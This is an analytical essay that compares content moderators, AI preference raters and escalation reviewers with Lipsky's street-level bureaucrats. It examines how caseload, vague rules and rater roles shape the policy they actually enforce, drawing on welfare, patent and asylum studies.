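# Human reviewers in AI oversight as street-level bureaucrats

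## Who reviews AI systems, and what a street-level bureaucrat is

Street-level bureaucrats are frontline workers, such as benefits caseworkers, police officers and teachers, who apply an organization's rules to individual cases with some discretion. Discretion is a worker's freedom to make choices that the rules do not settle or that nobody checks. The political scientist Michael Lipsky developed the idea in 1969 to explain how government treats people in practice. Technology companies now rely on workers in a comparable position. Content moderators decide whether posts or AI outputs break a platform's rules. Raters label or compare the outputs of AI models for training or evaluation. Escalation staff review flagged users and conversations, and decide whether to ban users or refer cases to outside authorities.

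A moderator's decision is often small. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff in 2020 at a mid-size chat platform, which they call by the pseudonym FanBase. One analyst said that when a user reports spam, she checks that the message is what the user claimed and runs the link through a virus checker. If the link is malicious, she deletes it and bans the sender.

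A rater compares pairs of chatbot replies and picks the better one in each pair. Suppose someone asks whether a rash needs a doctor, and the chatbot produces a short reply advising the person to wait two days and a long one listing six possible diseases. If the only criterion is helpfulness, the rater has to decide whether brevity or caution counts for more.

Escalation staff make fewer decisions, but the stakes are higher. When software flags a conversation about violence, a worker reads it and judges whether the user is writing fiction or planning an attack. In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned an account but did not alert the police. After a later mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town's people in April 2026 for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

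### Lipsky's claim about policy

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who constantly deals with citizens as a regular part of the job, works fairly independently within a bureaucracy, and can have a large effect on those citizens. He focused on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges.

Lipsky (1980) later argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that workers' decisions, their routines and their devices for coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A legislature can promise aid to poor families, but whether a family gets it depends on a caseworker, and the caseworkers' separate decisions add up to what the agency does. Lipsky believed, for example, that welfare offices hold down the number of people who seek help, even though caseworkers usually do not openly discourage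 anyone from applying. Explaining such a pattern requires studying caseworkers' daily work.

Simon (1983), in *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System*, recalled such a case from his time as a lawyer for welfare recipients in Boston. A mother had to produce recent letters from the four schools her children attended. She had supplied all four letters three times in the previous six months, but in August one school's office was shut. When it opened, she took the last letter to her caseworker, who answered, "There is nothing I can do," and the checks stopped. The caseworker later explained to Simon that she could do nothing herself because she handled ongoing cases, but that the mother could have got the grant back immediately by applying to the intake unit.

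As far as Simon's account shows, the caseworker broke no rule. Her discretion lay in what she left unsaid, which nobody was checking. In practice, the policy for this family was that one late letter ended the grant. A lawyer's memory of one client isn't evidence of how common this was, but it shows that a worker can change the outcome of a policy without disobeying it.

### From rule to decision

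On a large platform, moderators get involved late in the process. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, spent two years talking to six companies, including Meta and YouTube. Its *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the steps that most of them roughly follow. The company writes public rules and sometimes more detailed guidelines for moderators, with definitions, exceptions and examples that users may never see. When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known banned material and, if it finds no match, publishes the post within seconds. The post reaches a moderator only if a user reports it or if a classifier, a program trained to sort content into categories, flags it as a likely violation.

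Flagged posts wait in a queue, often while still visible to the public. Software usually sets the order. Meta ranks posts by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast they are spreading and how severe the harm would be. The moderator removes the post or leaves it up, and can pass a hard case to a senior colleague. The company may also suspend the account or refer illegal material to the police. Users can normally appeal a removal, and some services also hear appeals of decisions to leave a post up.

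FanBase expected established moderators to handle 500 reports a week. In a 40-hour week, that caseload (the number of cases a worker must decide in a given time) allows just under five minutes per report. The time needed varied widely. One analyst could recognize gore in about two seconds, while reports of extremism took far longer, partly because moderators had to weigh users' privacy against the chance of finding serious hate speech. Much of the checking was informal. Moderators asked questions in a shared chat room and would get a second opinion before deleting any very large room.

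Raters work further from the public. A language model fresh from its initial training imitates the patterns in its training text, harmful ones included, and developers use human judgments to correct this. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides its simplest form into four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs of the model by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. With two outputs, the record of which one the rater judged better is a preference label.
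2. Where several raters have judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can give any possible output a score for how well it meets the criterion.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Some other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels, so the raters' choices still affect how the model behaves.

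The developer's designers choose the criterion and write the raters' instructions, and small changes in wording can shift the answers. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" may guess at the designers' view, while one asked what most people would find offensive may guess at the public's. The material may come from real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked internal documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, which can include sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models.

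Designers check the labels mainly by mixing in gold-standard items, which are test cases with an answer fixed in advance, or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. They may also drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Coyne's list of designers' choices covers how to select raters, instruct them, check their labels and combine their judgments. It omits how long a rater gets for each comparison, which is one of the first things a student of caseworkers would ask about. Labels that pass the checks go into training. Users who eventually receive the chatbot's answers do not know that these labels exist and cannot appeal against them.

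OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company escalates cases. OpenAI writes the usage policies and the criteria for referral. According to its transparency page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (updated July 2026), classifiers, language models and blocklists are used to detect signs of a violation, and users can also report content. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or send the case for deeper investigation under structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

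The cases these reviewers see depend on what the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an earlier period when OpenAI's investigators looked for problems like fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so even a careful reviewer would not have received those cases through that search.

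OpenAI has since added such a search. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. A small, specially trained team reviews each case before anyone is notified. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* reports that OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. That target covers only one kind of alert and doesn't show how long a reviewer spends reading. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

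Mental health and behavioral experts help OpenAI with difficult cases, and users can appeal a ban. The company mentions no way to appeal the dismissal of a case, and it is hard to see who could, since a possible victim would not know that the conversation had taken place. Outsiders also have little to check. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or over two a day, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases staff reviewed, outsiders cannot tell from this figure how strict or lenient the reviewers were.

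### How far one decision reaches

When the FanBase analyst deletes a malicious link, the other messages on the platform don't change. A preference label can affect many more outputs, because the reward model can score answers to questions that no rater saw, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. If raters tend to pick the longer reply about the rash, the chatbot may start giving longer replies about tax law too. One label among many thousands probably changes the scores very little, but a preference that many raters share changes them more, and the effect reaches everyone who uses the model.

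The contrast is imperfect. Ofcom explains that platforms train their classifiers on content that people have already classified. Moderators' decisions can therefore also influence how software treats later posts. A moderator who deletes a FanBase chat room can affect hundreds of thousands of users at once. An escalation decision usually concerns a single account, but a mistake can lead to deaths.

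### Who employs the reviewers

FanBase employed its team of about 40 moderators directly, and they helped make the rules. One specialist told Roberts and colleagues that the moderation team, not the company, made the rules. On other platforms, moderators may work for a subcontractor. OpenAI describes its escalation reviewers as trained personnel but does not specify who employs them.

AI companies have outsourced at least some of their rating and labelling. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. More recently, the company has reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to read chat logs (Ferreira, 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*). Other workers sign up on task platforms' websites and take labelling jobs as they come, usually as independent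 contractors.

A reviewer's employer probably matters because it affects how easily the reviewer can reach whoever wrote the rules. A FanBase moderator who finds a rule unworkable can raise it with the policy team. A contractor who finds an instruction ambiguous may have no contact with its author, and then has to decide alone what it means.

### Written policy, enforced policy and drift

Written policy is the rules and guidelines an organization tells its reviewers to apply. Enforced policy is the pattern in the decisions they make. Drift is a systematic gap between the two. A team that wrongly removes some posts and wrongly keeps others in no pattern is making errors, but if the posts it wrongly removes are mostly in one dialect, it is enforcing a different policy from the written one.

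A similar concern came up on the FanBase team in 2020, when false claims about the US election were spreading in the platform's right-wing chat rooms. One analyst argued that the largely left-leaning team was giving those rooms too much leeway for fear of being biased against them. If so, the team was enforcing the written standard more leniently in those rooms. This was one person's impression, and testing it would require comparing decisions on similar posts across rooms. The team debated for an hour or two, reached no real conclusion, and ended up warning some individual users. Roberts and colleagues describe the episode as a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation, so the frontline workers were filling a gap in the written policy as well as possibly departing from it.

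Written policy can also contradict itself. Simon describes a handbook that told Massachusetts caseworkers to estimate monthly income by averaging an applicant's three most recent weekly pay stubs and multiplying by 4.3. For someone who earns $100 a week but works only three weeks a month, this gives $430 instead of $300, so the grant is too small. One caseworker knew that the result violated the regulation but followed the handbook because he felt bound by it. Platforms with public rules and separate internal guidelines can have the same problem, so anyone who measures drift has to specify which text they are measuring it from.

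It is not even obvious that designers want raters to enforce the designers' own policy. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what the public believes, or have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the population. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake in the first role, but in the third the designers have reason to defer to the rater. The notion of drift therefore fits best when raters stand in for the designers, and gold-standard items suit that case too. Agreement between raters is a weaker check, because raters who all misread an instruction in the same way will still agree.

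Escalation seems to be the hardest of the three to measure. OpenAI calls its criteria for police referral "flexible" because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. That reason is sensible, but a looser written policy makes it harder to tell whether a given decision departs from it.

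## The theory of frontline discretion and how well it fits AI reviewers

Welfare offices and moderation teams sometimes enforce something other than their written policy. Lipsky thought working conditions explained such gaps better than workers' prejudice or poor training. He cited the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who reviewed studies of doctors and concluded that the immediate work environment explains some important parts of professional performance far better than training does. If the same holds for AI reviewers, hiring people with different opinions may change the enforced policy less than one would expect, because the new staff will face the same queue and vague rules.

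### How working conditions lead to coping

The argument starts from the fact that frontline workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and often too little information about each one. Lipsky mentions a criminal court where an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. A legal aid lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients while actively working for about a dozen.

Lipsky argued that demand for a public service grows to meet the supply, so an agency that hires more people serves more clients but spends about the same time on each. He compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted more drivers until traffic was as slow as before. When Boston opened small city halls in its neighborhoods, requests for city services rose by a third. A new caseworker takes over part of each colleague's load, but much of that consists of cases the colleague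 had already set aside.

The categories an agency offers also affect demand. Boston's schools once assigned 4,000 pupils to classes for intellectual disability and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, although specialists would have expected roughly equal numbers. Lipsky inferred that the gap came from which classes existed and where staff preferred to send children.

Frontline workers also face conflicting goals, a problem that more time per case would not solve. Legislators who disagree about a program's purpose often leave the agency to resolve the conflict. Police officers have to keep order and also enforce the law, and welfare offices have to support poor families while discouraging them from relying on support. When these goals conflict in a particular case, the worker has to choose between them.

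It is then hard to tell whether the worker chose well. A training program that finds jobs for 40 percent of its trainees may be excellent or poor, depending on how employable they already were. Agencies therefore count what they can, such as arrests or closed cases, and workers adjust their behavior to what is counted. The sociologist Peter Blau studied an employment agency that began to judge its counselors by how many people they placed in jobs. The counselors shifted their effort toward people who were easy to place.

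Finally, clients usually cannot leave. A person who needs welfare has no rival office to try, so the agency loses little by treating them badly. Lipsky pointed out that private doctors also neglect patients where doctors are scarce, and become more attentive when patients have alternatives.

Workers cope with these conditions by adopting shortcuts and routines when demand exceeds the time and resources available. One way is to ration services, which they can usually do without openly refusing anyone. Housing inspectors in Boston could drop a complaint after finding nobody home three times, which was more likely when the inspector was unreliable about appointments. In one legal aid program, about 40 percent of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some may no longer have needed a lawyer, but Lipsky suspected that others gave up because they had to wait.

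Routines can also hide unusual cases. Carl Hosticka studied lawyers in two legal aid offices. Under their professional norms, the lawyers were supposed to treat each client individually, but they worked through a general intake form, then a more detailed one that the office secretary had selected for that type of problem. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. A lawyer who asks only what is on the form will mostly find cases that fit the form, and may conclude that the form works well.

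Workers also cope by changing how they think about their jobs and clients. A teacher with too many pupils may decide that the job is to help a few of them properly. A police officer who sees an offense and makes no arrest may privately think of the job as keeping the peace. Lipsky argued that workers keep these private definitions because giving them up would bring back the strain. Workers who cannot lower their aims often quit, which leaves the agency with the staff least bothered by the gap between its goals and its practice. Workers may also decide that certain clients deserve less. Lipsky's account allows for prejudice here, because workers need to sort people quickly and can use society's stereotypes to do it.

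The theory's steps are clear, but it is hard to test. Lipsky said that it applies only where the five conditions hold, and that lawyers with four or five cases at a time would behave differently. But he also warned that modest cuts in caseload would probably change little. He would not expect teachers to handle discipline differently if their classes shrank from 30 pupils to 25. The cut might be too small to reach the threshold at which practice improves, habits formed under pressure might persist, and the other conditions would remain. These reasons are sensible, but they allow a defender of the theory to explain away most disappointing results, since any caseload cut that changes nothing can be called too small.

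### Targets, deserving clients and narrowed roles

Evelyn Brodkin, who has studied welfare offices in Chicago, developed the point about measurement in *Policy Work* (2011), which examines how caseworkers adapt when managers govern by performance targets. If managers count how many clients enroll in a job-search class but not whether the class suits them, caseworkers have good reason to fill the seats and little reason to ask about a sick child at home. The target shifts effort toward enrollment even if every caseworker cares about the families.

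FanBase's weekly target for reports could work the same way. A moderator who falls behind can catch up by choosing quick reports of gore over slow ones of extremism, where the software allows a choice, or by reading the slow ones less closely. Either would leave the rule against extremism less well enforced than the rule against gore, even if the moderator had no opinion about extremism.

Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno put more weight on workers' moral judgments. For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), they collected stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counselors. In these stories, workers often judged what kind of person they were dealing with before considering what to do with the rules. They might bend a rule or put in extra hours for someone who seemed deserving, but apply the rules to the letter when someone seemed undeserving.

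Stories are weak evidence of how often workers go out of their way for a favored client, since people choose which ones to tell. But workers who do this make more work for themselves, which complicates the idea that discretion mainly saves effort. A lighter caseload might give them more time to do it, so it could reduce careless decisions without bringing the policy they enforce closer to the written one.

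Zacka (2017), a political theorist, describes what the pressure feels like in *When the State Meets the Street*. He spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. On his first day, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments, at the start of the season for help with heating bills. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt an urge to drop everything and help, then an urge to put the man in his place. He stared blankly and said that he was just doing his job. That afternoon a case manager told him he could send her anyone he thought needed to be seen. This gave him some discretion, and he noticed that he could hide it by still saying he was just doing his job.

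Zacka draws on such experiences to identify three ways a worker's view of the role can narrow. The caregiver becomes absorbed in the needs of particular clients, the enforcer in making people comply, and the indifferent worker in moving cases along. Zacka thinks a good official has to keep efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect in mind together. Narrowing the role relieves the strain of trying to meet all these demands with too few resources. The narrowing is hard to detect because the worker may remain competent, dedicated and within the rules.

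Three such people could reach different decisions about the same flagged conversation, in which a user describes hurting a former boss. The indifferent reviewer might clear it to keep the queue moving. The enforcer might see a threat and ban the account, while the caregiver might see someone in distress whom a ban would isolate further. Under flexible criteria, all three could probably defend their decisions, so auditors who looked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong.

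Part of Zacka's remedy is to keep a mix of outlooks in each team, so that colleagues point out what others miss. FanBase's moderators had something like this in the chat room where they asked for second opinions. A rater working alone at home may have no such colleagues. A mix of outlooks also has a drawback that matters on a large platform, because when reviewers decide alone, the outcome depends partly on who happens to open the case.

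### The five conditions applied to AI reviewers

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) provide some of the best field evidence on labelling in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two companies that label images for other firms and conducted 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires paid its around 200 employees a fixed wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture or sometimes per label.

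The table combines this evidence with what is known about FanBase and OpenAI. The entries are rough judgments, since one chat platform and one AI company can't represent all the others.

| Lipsky's condition | Content moderators | Raters | Escalation staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few resources for the task | Good fit: FanBase expected 500 reports a week from an established moderator | Varies: payment per item rewards speed, while a fixed wage does so less directly | Good fit: a tiny group at OpenAI reportedly could not keep up with the messages |
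| Demand grows with supply | Good fit: easier reporting and better classifiers probably bring in more flags | Poor fit: the developer decides how many labels to buy | Good fit: a new search for signs of self-harm produces new cases |
| Vague or conflicting goals | Good fit: users' privacy competes with the search for hate speech | Good fit for judging which reply is more helpful, poorer for outlining a dent in a car | Good fit: a user's privacy competes with the safety of possible victims |
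| Performance that is hard to measure | Partial fit: a manager can recheck a post but may not know the right answer either | Partial fit: gold-standard items need a question with an agreed answer | Very good fit: the company seldom learns what a dismissed user went on to do |
| Clients who cannot leave | Partial fit: users can change platforms but may lose their contacts | Poor fit: raters have no clients in the ordinary sense | Good fit: closing an account does not undo a police referral, and a possible victim may never have been a user |

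Escalation staff come closest to Lipsky's description. He stressed that agencies rarely know what would have happened without their intervention, and this measurement problem applies especially to escalation staff. If OpenAI refers a user to the police and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or the user may have been writing a novel and never planned an attack.

OpenAI's search for signs of self-harm also resembles the Boston school classes. Once a category and a team exist, recorded demand can rise sharply even if users feel no different. Additional reviewers may therefore read more conversations rather than spend more time on each.

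The theory fits raters less well. They have no crowd of clients waiting, and a developer that has enough labels can stop ordering more. Any pressure to hurry has to come from elsewhere, such as deadlines or pay. A freelancer in Sofia who was paid per picture earned half as much per hour when spending twice as long on each one. Piece rates could produce the same shortcuts as a long queue, but hiring more raters would not fix the problem, whereas paying for time might.

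Lipsky's 1969 paper had a different list of conditions, which included physical or psychological threat. He thought the possibility of violence shaped police officers' behavior even on quiet days. Reviewers who work behind a screen are largely spared that. They also don't need to win a stranger's obedience on the spot, a need that Lipsky considered a major reason officers and teachers rely on shows of authority.

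### Does the comparison need a meeting with the public?

A strict reader of Lipsky could reject the comparison between raters and street-level bureaucrats, because Lipsky's definition requires constant interaction with citizens and raters usually don't meet the people their labels affect. Zacka draws a similar line. He would arguably include emergency call operators, because callers make some of the same emotional demands as people at a counter, but he excludes data transcribers at the American tax agency, who have no direct contact with taxpayers. A rater comparing two chatbot replies looks more like a transcriber. Moderators and escalation staff fall somewhere in between, since they read a particular person's words but may never communicate with that person.

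The objection is right that raters are not street-level bureaucrats in the original sense, but only some parts of the theory depend on contact with clients. Judging the person before applying the rule does, because the worker has to know something about the person. A rater who sees two replies about tax law has almost nothing to go on, while an escalation reviewer who reads weeks of messages may form a vivid picture of their author. Vague instructions, poor measures of quality and pressure to hurry can affect even people who never meet a client.

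Distance may protect people from a reviewer's dislike of their accent or manner, but it also removes a way of correcting mistakes. The mother in Simon's story could bring the missing letter to her caseworker and argue. A chatbot user has nobody to argue with, and raters who misunderstood a question never hear about it.

A second difficulty is that AI reviewers mostly work for private companies. Zacka leaves for-profit agencies out of his book because their employees often have different motives and their managers also have to serve shareholders. Lipsky described people who entered public service hoping to help and then lowered their aims to fit the job. A freelancer who labels pictures for a few cents each may never have hoped to help. Economists' models, in which an employer tries to align a worker's incentives with its own, may describe that freelancer better. Escalation staff who deal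 with suicidal users are probably closer to Lipsky's social workers.

Unlike a welfare office, a private company also has competitors. A chatbot user who dislikes the answers can try another product, which gives the developer a reason to care about the quality of its labels. This pressure is weak where users cannot see the fault. For example, a reply may look helpful even though it leaves out an important warning.

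### Who decides what a label means

A more fundamental objection is that raters may have too little discretion for the theory to matter. Zacka excludes toll collectors because their choices are so limited that machines have often replaced them. Miceli and colleagues argue that research on labelling has paid too much attention to the biases of individual workers. In their account, the client who orders the labels chooses the categories, the labelling company passes them down, and the workers come to treat them as a technical matter instead of someone's choice.

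In one project they watched in Sofia, for example, a Spanish client sent photographs of damaged cars, step-by-step instructions and its own labelling software. For each picture, the worker chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. A project manager named Ali reviewed the pictures daily. When workers labelled inconsistently, he called them into the office for what the founder described as alignment meetings. Ali did not know what the labels were for, and he had not asked, because the instructions normally contained everything needed to do the work.

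The researchers found an exception in Buenos Aires. A large company choosing between several labelling firms asked a team of reviewers to count and classify the vehicles in gas station footage and let them choose the categories. The team started with five, including cars, trucks and vans, but soon had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Even with this unusual freedom, the reviewers tried to guess what someone higher up wanted, and several worried about what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," one said.

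This is good evidence that labelling workers can have little say over categories, but it is less clear how widely the finding applies. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional hierarchies over task platforms, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. They also expected conflicts over power to be more visible among workers from vulnerable groups. The work they studied was labelling images, where a client can often specify the answer in more detail than for a question such as which of two replies is kinder.

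Some discretion remained even in the car project. The founder said that problems usually came from different interpretations, for example of how severe a dent was. If the instructions had settled every case, the company would not have needed alignment meetings. Ali reduced the disagreement through these meetings, but in doing so also decided what the client's words meant.

Developers also differ in how tightly they control their raters. Coyne compares two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so they had more of the discretion that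 the theory describes. Researchers have since tried to measure how much room for judgment such instructions leave, some using ideas from the legal theory of discretion.

The objection also addresses a gap in the original theory. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* draws on a qualitative study to argue that Lipsky left out the discretion of senior managers, whose choices can help create the confused policies and scarce resources that frontline workers have to cope with. A developer can create similar problems by asking for "harmless" replies without defining the word, or by setting a piece rate that penalizes careful reading. Finding out whose values a model ends up with therefore means studying the people who wrote the categories as well as those who applied them. Evidence that raters followed their instructions closely would not show whose values shaped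 those instructions.

### When departing from the guideline is a mistake

A gap between the written policy and the policy raters enforce is not always a fault. It depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have: extension (standing in for the designers), evidence (supplying information) or authority (deciding as representatives of the public).

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur. A rater compares two replies, one that prints the slur and one that masks it with asterisks. Under the guideline, raters should prefer the masked version, but she picks the other because changing the lyrics seems worse to her than printing the slur.

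When a rater accepts content that the guideline classes as offensive, the meaning of her answer depends on her role. If her job is to apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, she has made an error. They can overrule her, and they have grounds to drop her from the pool if she keeps doing it. If the designers want to learn what the public finds offensive, her answer is useful information. If 35 out of 100 representative raters answer as she did, about a third of the public may find the guideline too strict. Discarding those answers or recording only the majority's choice would spoil the estimate. If the designers have given a representative group the authority to decide, her answer is a vote, and they should not have used the guideline to direct it.

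The role designers choose for raters therefore affects every stage of the work. Designers who want stand-ins should recruit people who think as they do. For a question about drug doses, they need raters who know about drugs. For a question about public opinion, they need a representative sample, and low agreement among the raters may reflect a divided public. The requirements are strictest when raters are meant to have authority. In Coyne's view, being hired does not by itself give a single rater any authority. The group has to be random or representative, and the designers probably also have to accept in advance that its decisions will count.

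Coping by rushing is a problem in all three roles. If the rater had chosen the first reply without reading either, her label would not reflect the designers' view, the public's or her own. Honest disagreement, by contrast, is an error only in the first role. But a developer that sees a label contradicting the guideline cannot tell from that label alone whether the rater objected to the rule or was in a hurry.

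Coyne also thinks that many projects mix incompatible roles. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whose idea of harmless to use. Raters may decide that differently, and the reward model then learns from a mix of their answers. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little. The suggestion is untested, but it offers an explanation other than caseload or prejudice, and it matches Lipsky's claim that unclear goals leave workers to decide the purpose of the job for themselves.

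Mixed roles can also blur responsibility. A company might tell the public that its raters represent society while quietly removing those who disagree with its staff. It would then appear to share responsibility for the results even though it kept nearly all the control.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation by dimension and giving each part the role that suits it. The designers may decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and raters can extend that choice. Checking a stated drug dose calls for evidence about facts, while judging whether a song lyric is offensive calls for evidence about community standards. Coyne recommends the authority role for politically disputed matters, such as whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won but argues that refusing to answer still raises a question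 of democratic legitimacy. Critics could reply that no vote should decide whether a chatbot states a plain fact.

Another objection to the authority role is that raters are unlikely to have independent authority over the designers who hire them, write the questions and combine the answers. Coyne answers that organizations can delegate power and then keep their distance, as governments do when they create independent agencies. That is possible in principle, but independent agencies usually have legal protections, and a freelancer whom the company can drop for unexpected answers has none. The workers Miceli and colleagues met in Argentina worried about what the client wanted, so they were not acting much like legislators.

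Splitting the work would probably make each question clearer. "Is this dose correct?" leaves less room for reviewers to define the job for themselves than "Which reply is better?", and Coyne cites research in which separate labels for each aspect worked better than a single overall label. But splitting would also mean more questions, so a developer that replaced one comparison with five questions and paid for the same amount of time would raise the caseload.

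Specialization has another drawback, which Lipsky saw in public agencies. A welfare worker who only checks eligibility no longer has to weigh it against a family's other needs, and may stop noticing them. Similarly, one group of raters could approve a reply's facts and another its tone while nobody asks whether it was a good answer to a frightened person. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. Coyne says only that designers must again choose whether to settle this themselves, gather evidence or hand the decision to others.

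## What caseload does to decisions in public agencies

Lipsky expected overloaded workers to decide cases differently, but comparing busy offices with quiet ones is a poor way to check. KBIA (2026), a public radio station in Missouri, reported on a former child-abuse investigator named Allen, who had more than 30 open cases when she quit, although the state's goal is 15 at most. She recalled being asked by email why she hadn't finished a case she thought was not ready to close. If investigators like her confirm less abuse than colleagues with 15 cases, the caseload may be the reason, but districts with heavy caseloads may also have less experienced staff or serve different families.

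Economists and legal scholars avoid this problem by studying instances where the workload changed, or a case went to one official instead of another, for reasons unrelated to the case.

### Patent examiners with less time

The strongest evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application. The hours depend on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15 percent. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools, the hours fall from 19.7 to 10.2. The office enforces these hours through quotas, so an examiner promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 has to decide about twice as many applications in the same time.

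Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications whose review ended between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result can't come from lenient people winning more promotions. Examiners' grant rates rose with each promotion and were 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. The office granted 68 percent of applications overall. After the researchers accounted for years of experience, the gap between the two grades was 10.3 points.

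Examiners also seem to have searched less. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier inventions that each cover part of it, then explain why a skilled person would have combined them. This takes longer than rejecting it on other grounds, and obviousness fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection between GS-7 and GS-14. The share of earlier inventions listed in granted patents that came from examiners also fell by about 5 percentage points, or 2 after allowing for experience. This share is a crude measure of searching because it leaves out every application that failed.

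Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra patents were weak by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both foreign offices than inventions approved by GS-7 examiners.

Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so attributing the rise in grant rates to hours requires ruling out the other changes. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group essentially at random, and features that examiners couldn't influence, such as whether the applicant had already filed abroad, barely changed with grade. Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern either. Grant rates jumped on promotion but eventually fell while the examiner stayed in the same grade. By the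 ninth year at GS-14, they were more than 5 points below where they had started. Grant rates also did not jump when examiners received pay rises within a grade.

Weaker supervision is the most serious rival explanation, because examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions at the last two promotions. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, and most of the fall in rejections was in the most time-consuming kind. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks earlier, but to explain the results they would have had to do so on the day of the promotion and then gradually tighten them again, which seems unlikely.

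Lipsky thought modest cuts in caseload would change little. In the Patent Office, the modest change in hours at each promotion did matter, but it reduced the time available. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) studies a change in the other direction. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrate's court districts, for reasons unrelated to the performance of the judges there. The civil caseload per judge fell substantially, the judges put more resources into each case, and plaintiffs won more often. The extra staff therefore changed how judges treated individual cases, contrary to what one would expect from Lipsky's comparison with the Long Island Expressway.

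### How much depends on who gets the case

An official who approves 70 percent of cases may be lenient or may receive stronger cases. Near-random assignment makes it possible to tell which. If a clerk or a computer assigns cases without looking at their merits, every official gets about the same mix over several hundred cases, so a large gap in approval rates must come from the officials.

The fewer cases two reviewers decide, the larger the gap between their approval rates must be to suggest a real difference. Suppose both would approve half of all cases in the long run. If each decides 500 cases, their approval rates will usually be within about 6 points of each other, but with only 20 cases each, chance alone can produce a gap of 30 points.

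In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) applied this reasoning to US asylum claims, which clerks often assign at random. They obtained 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, and compared officials in the same office who decided claims from the same country. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. In one regional office, some asylum officers approved no Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68 percent.

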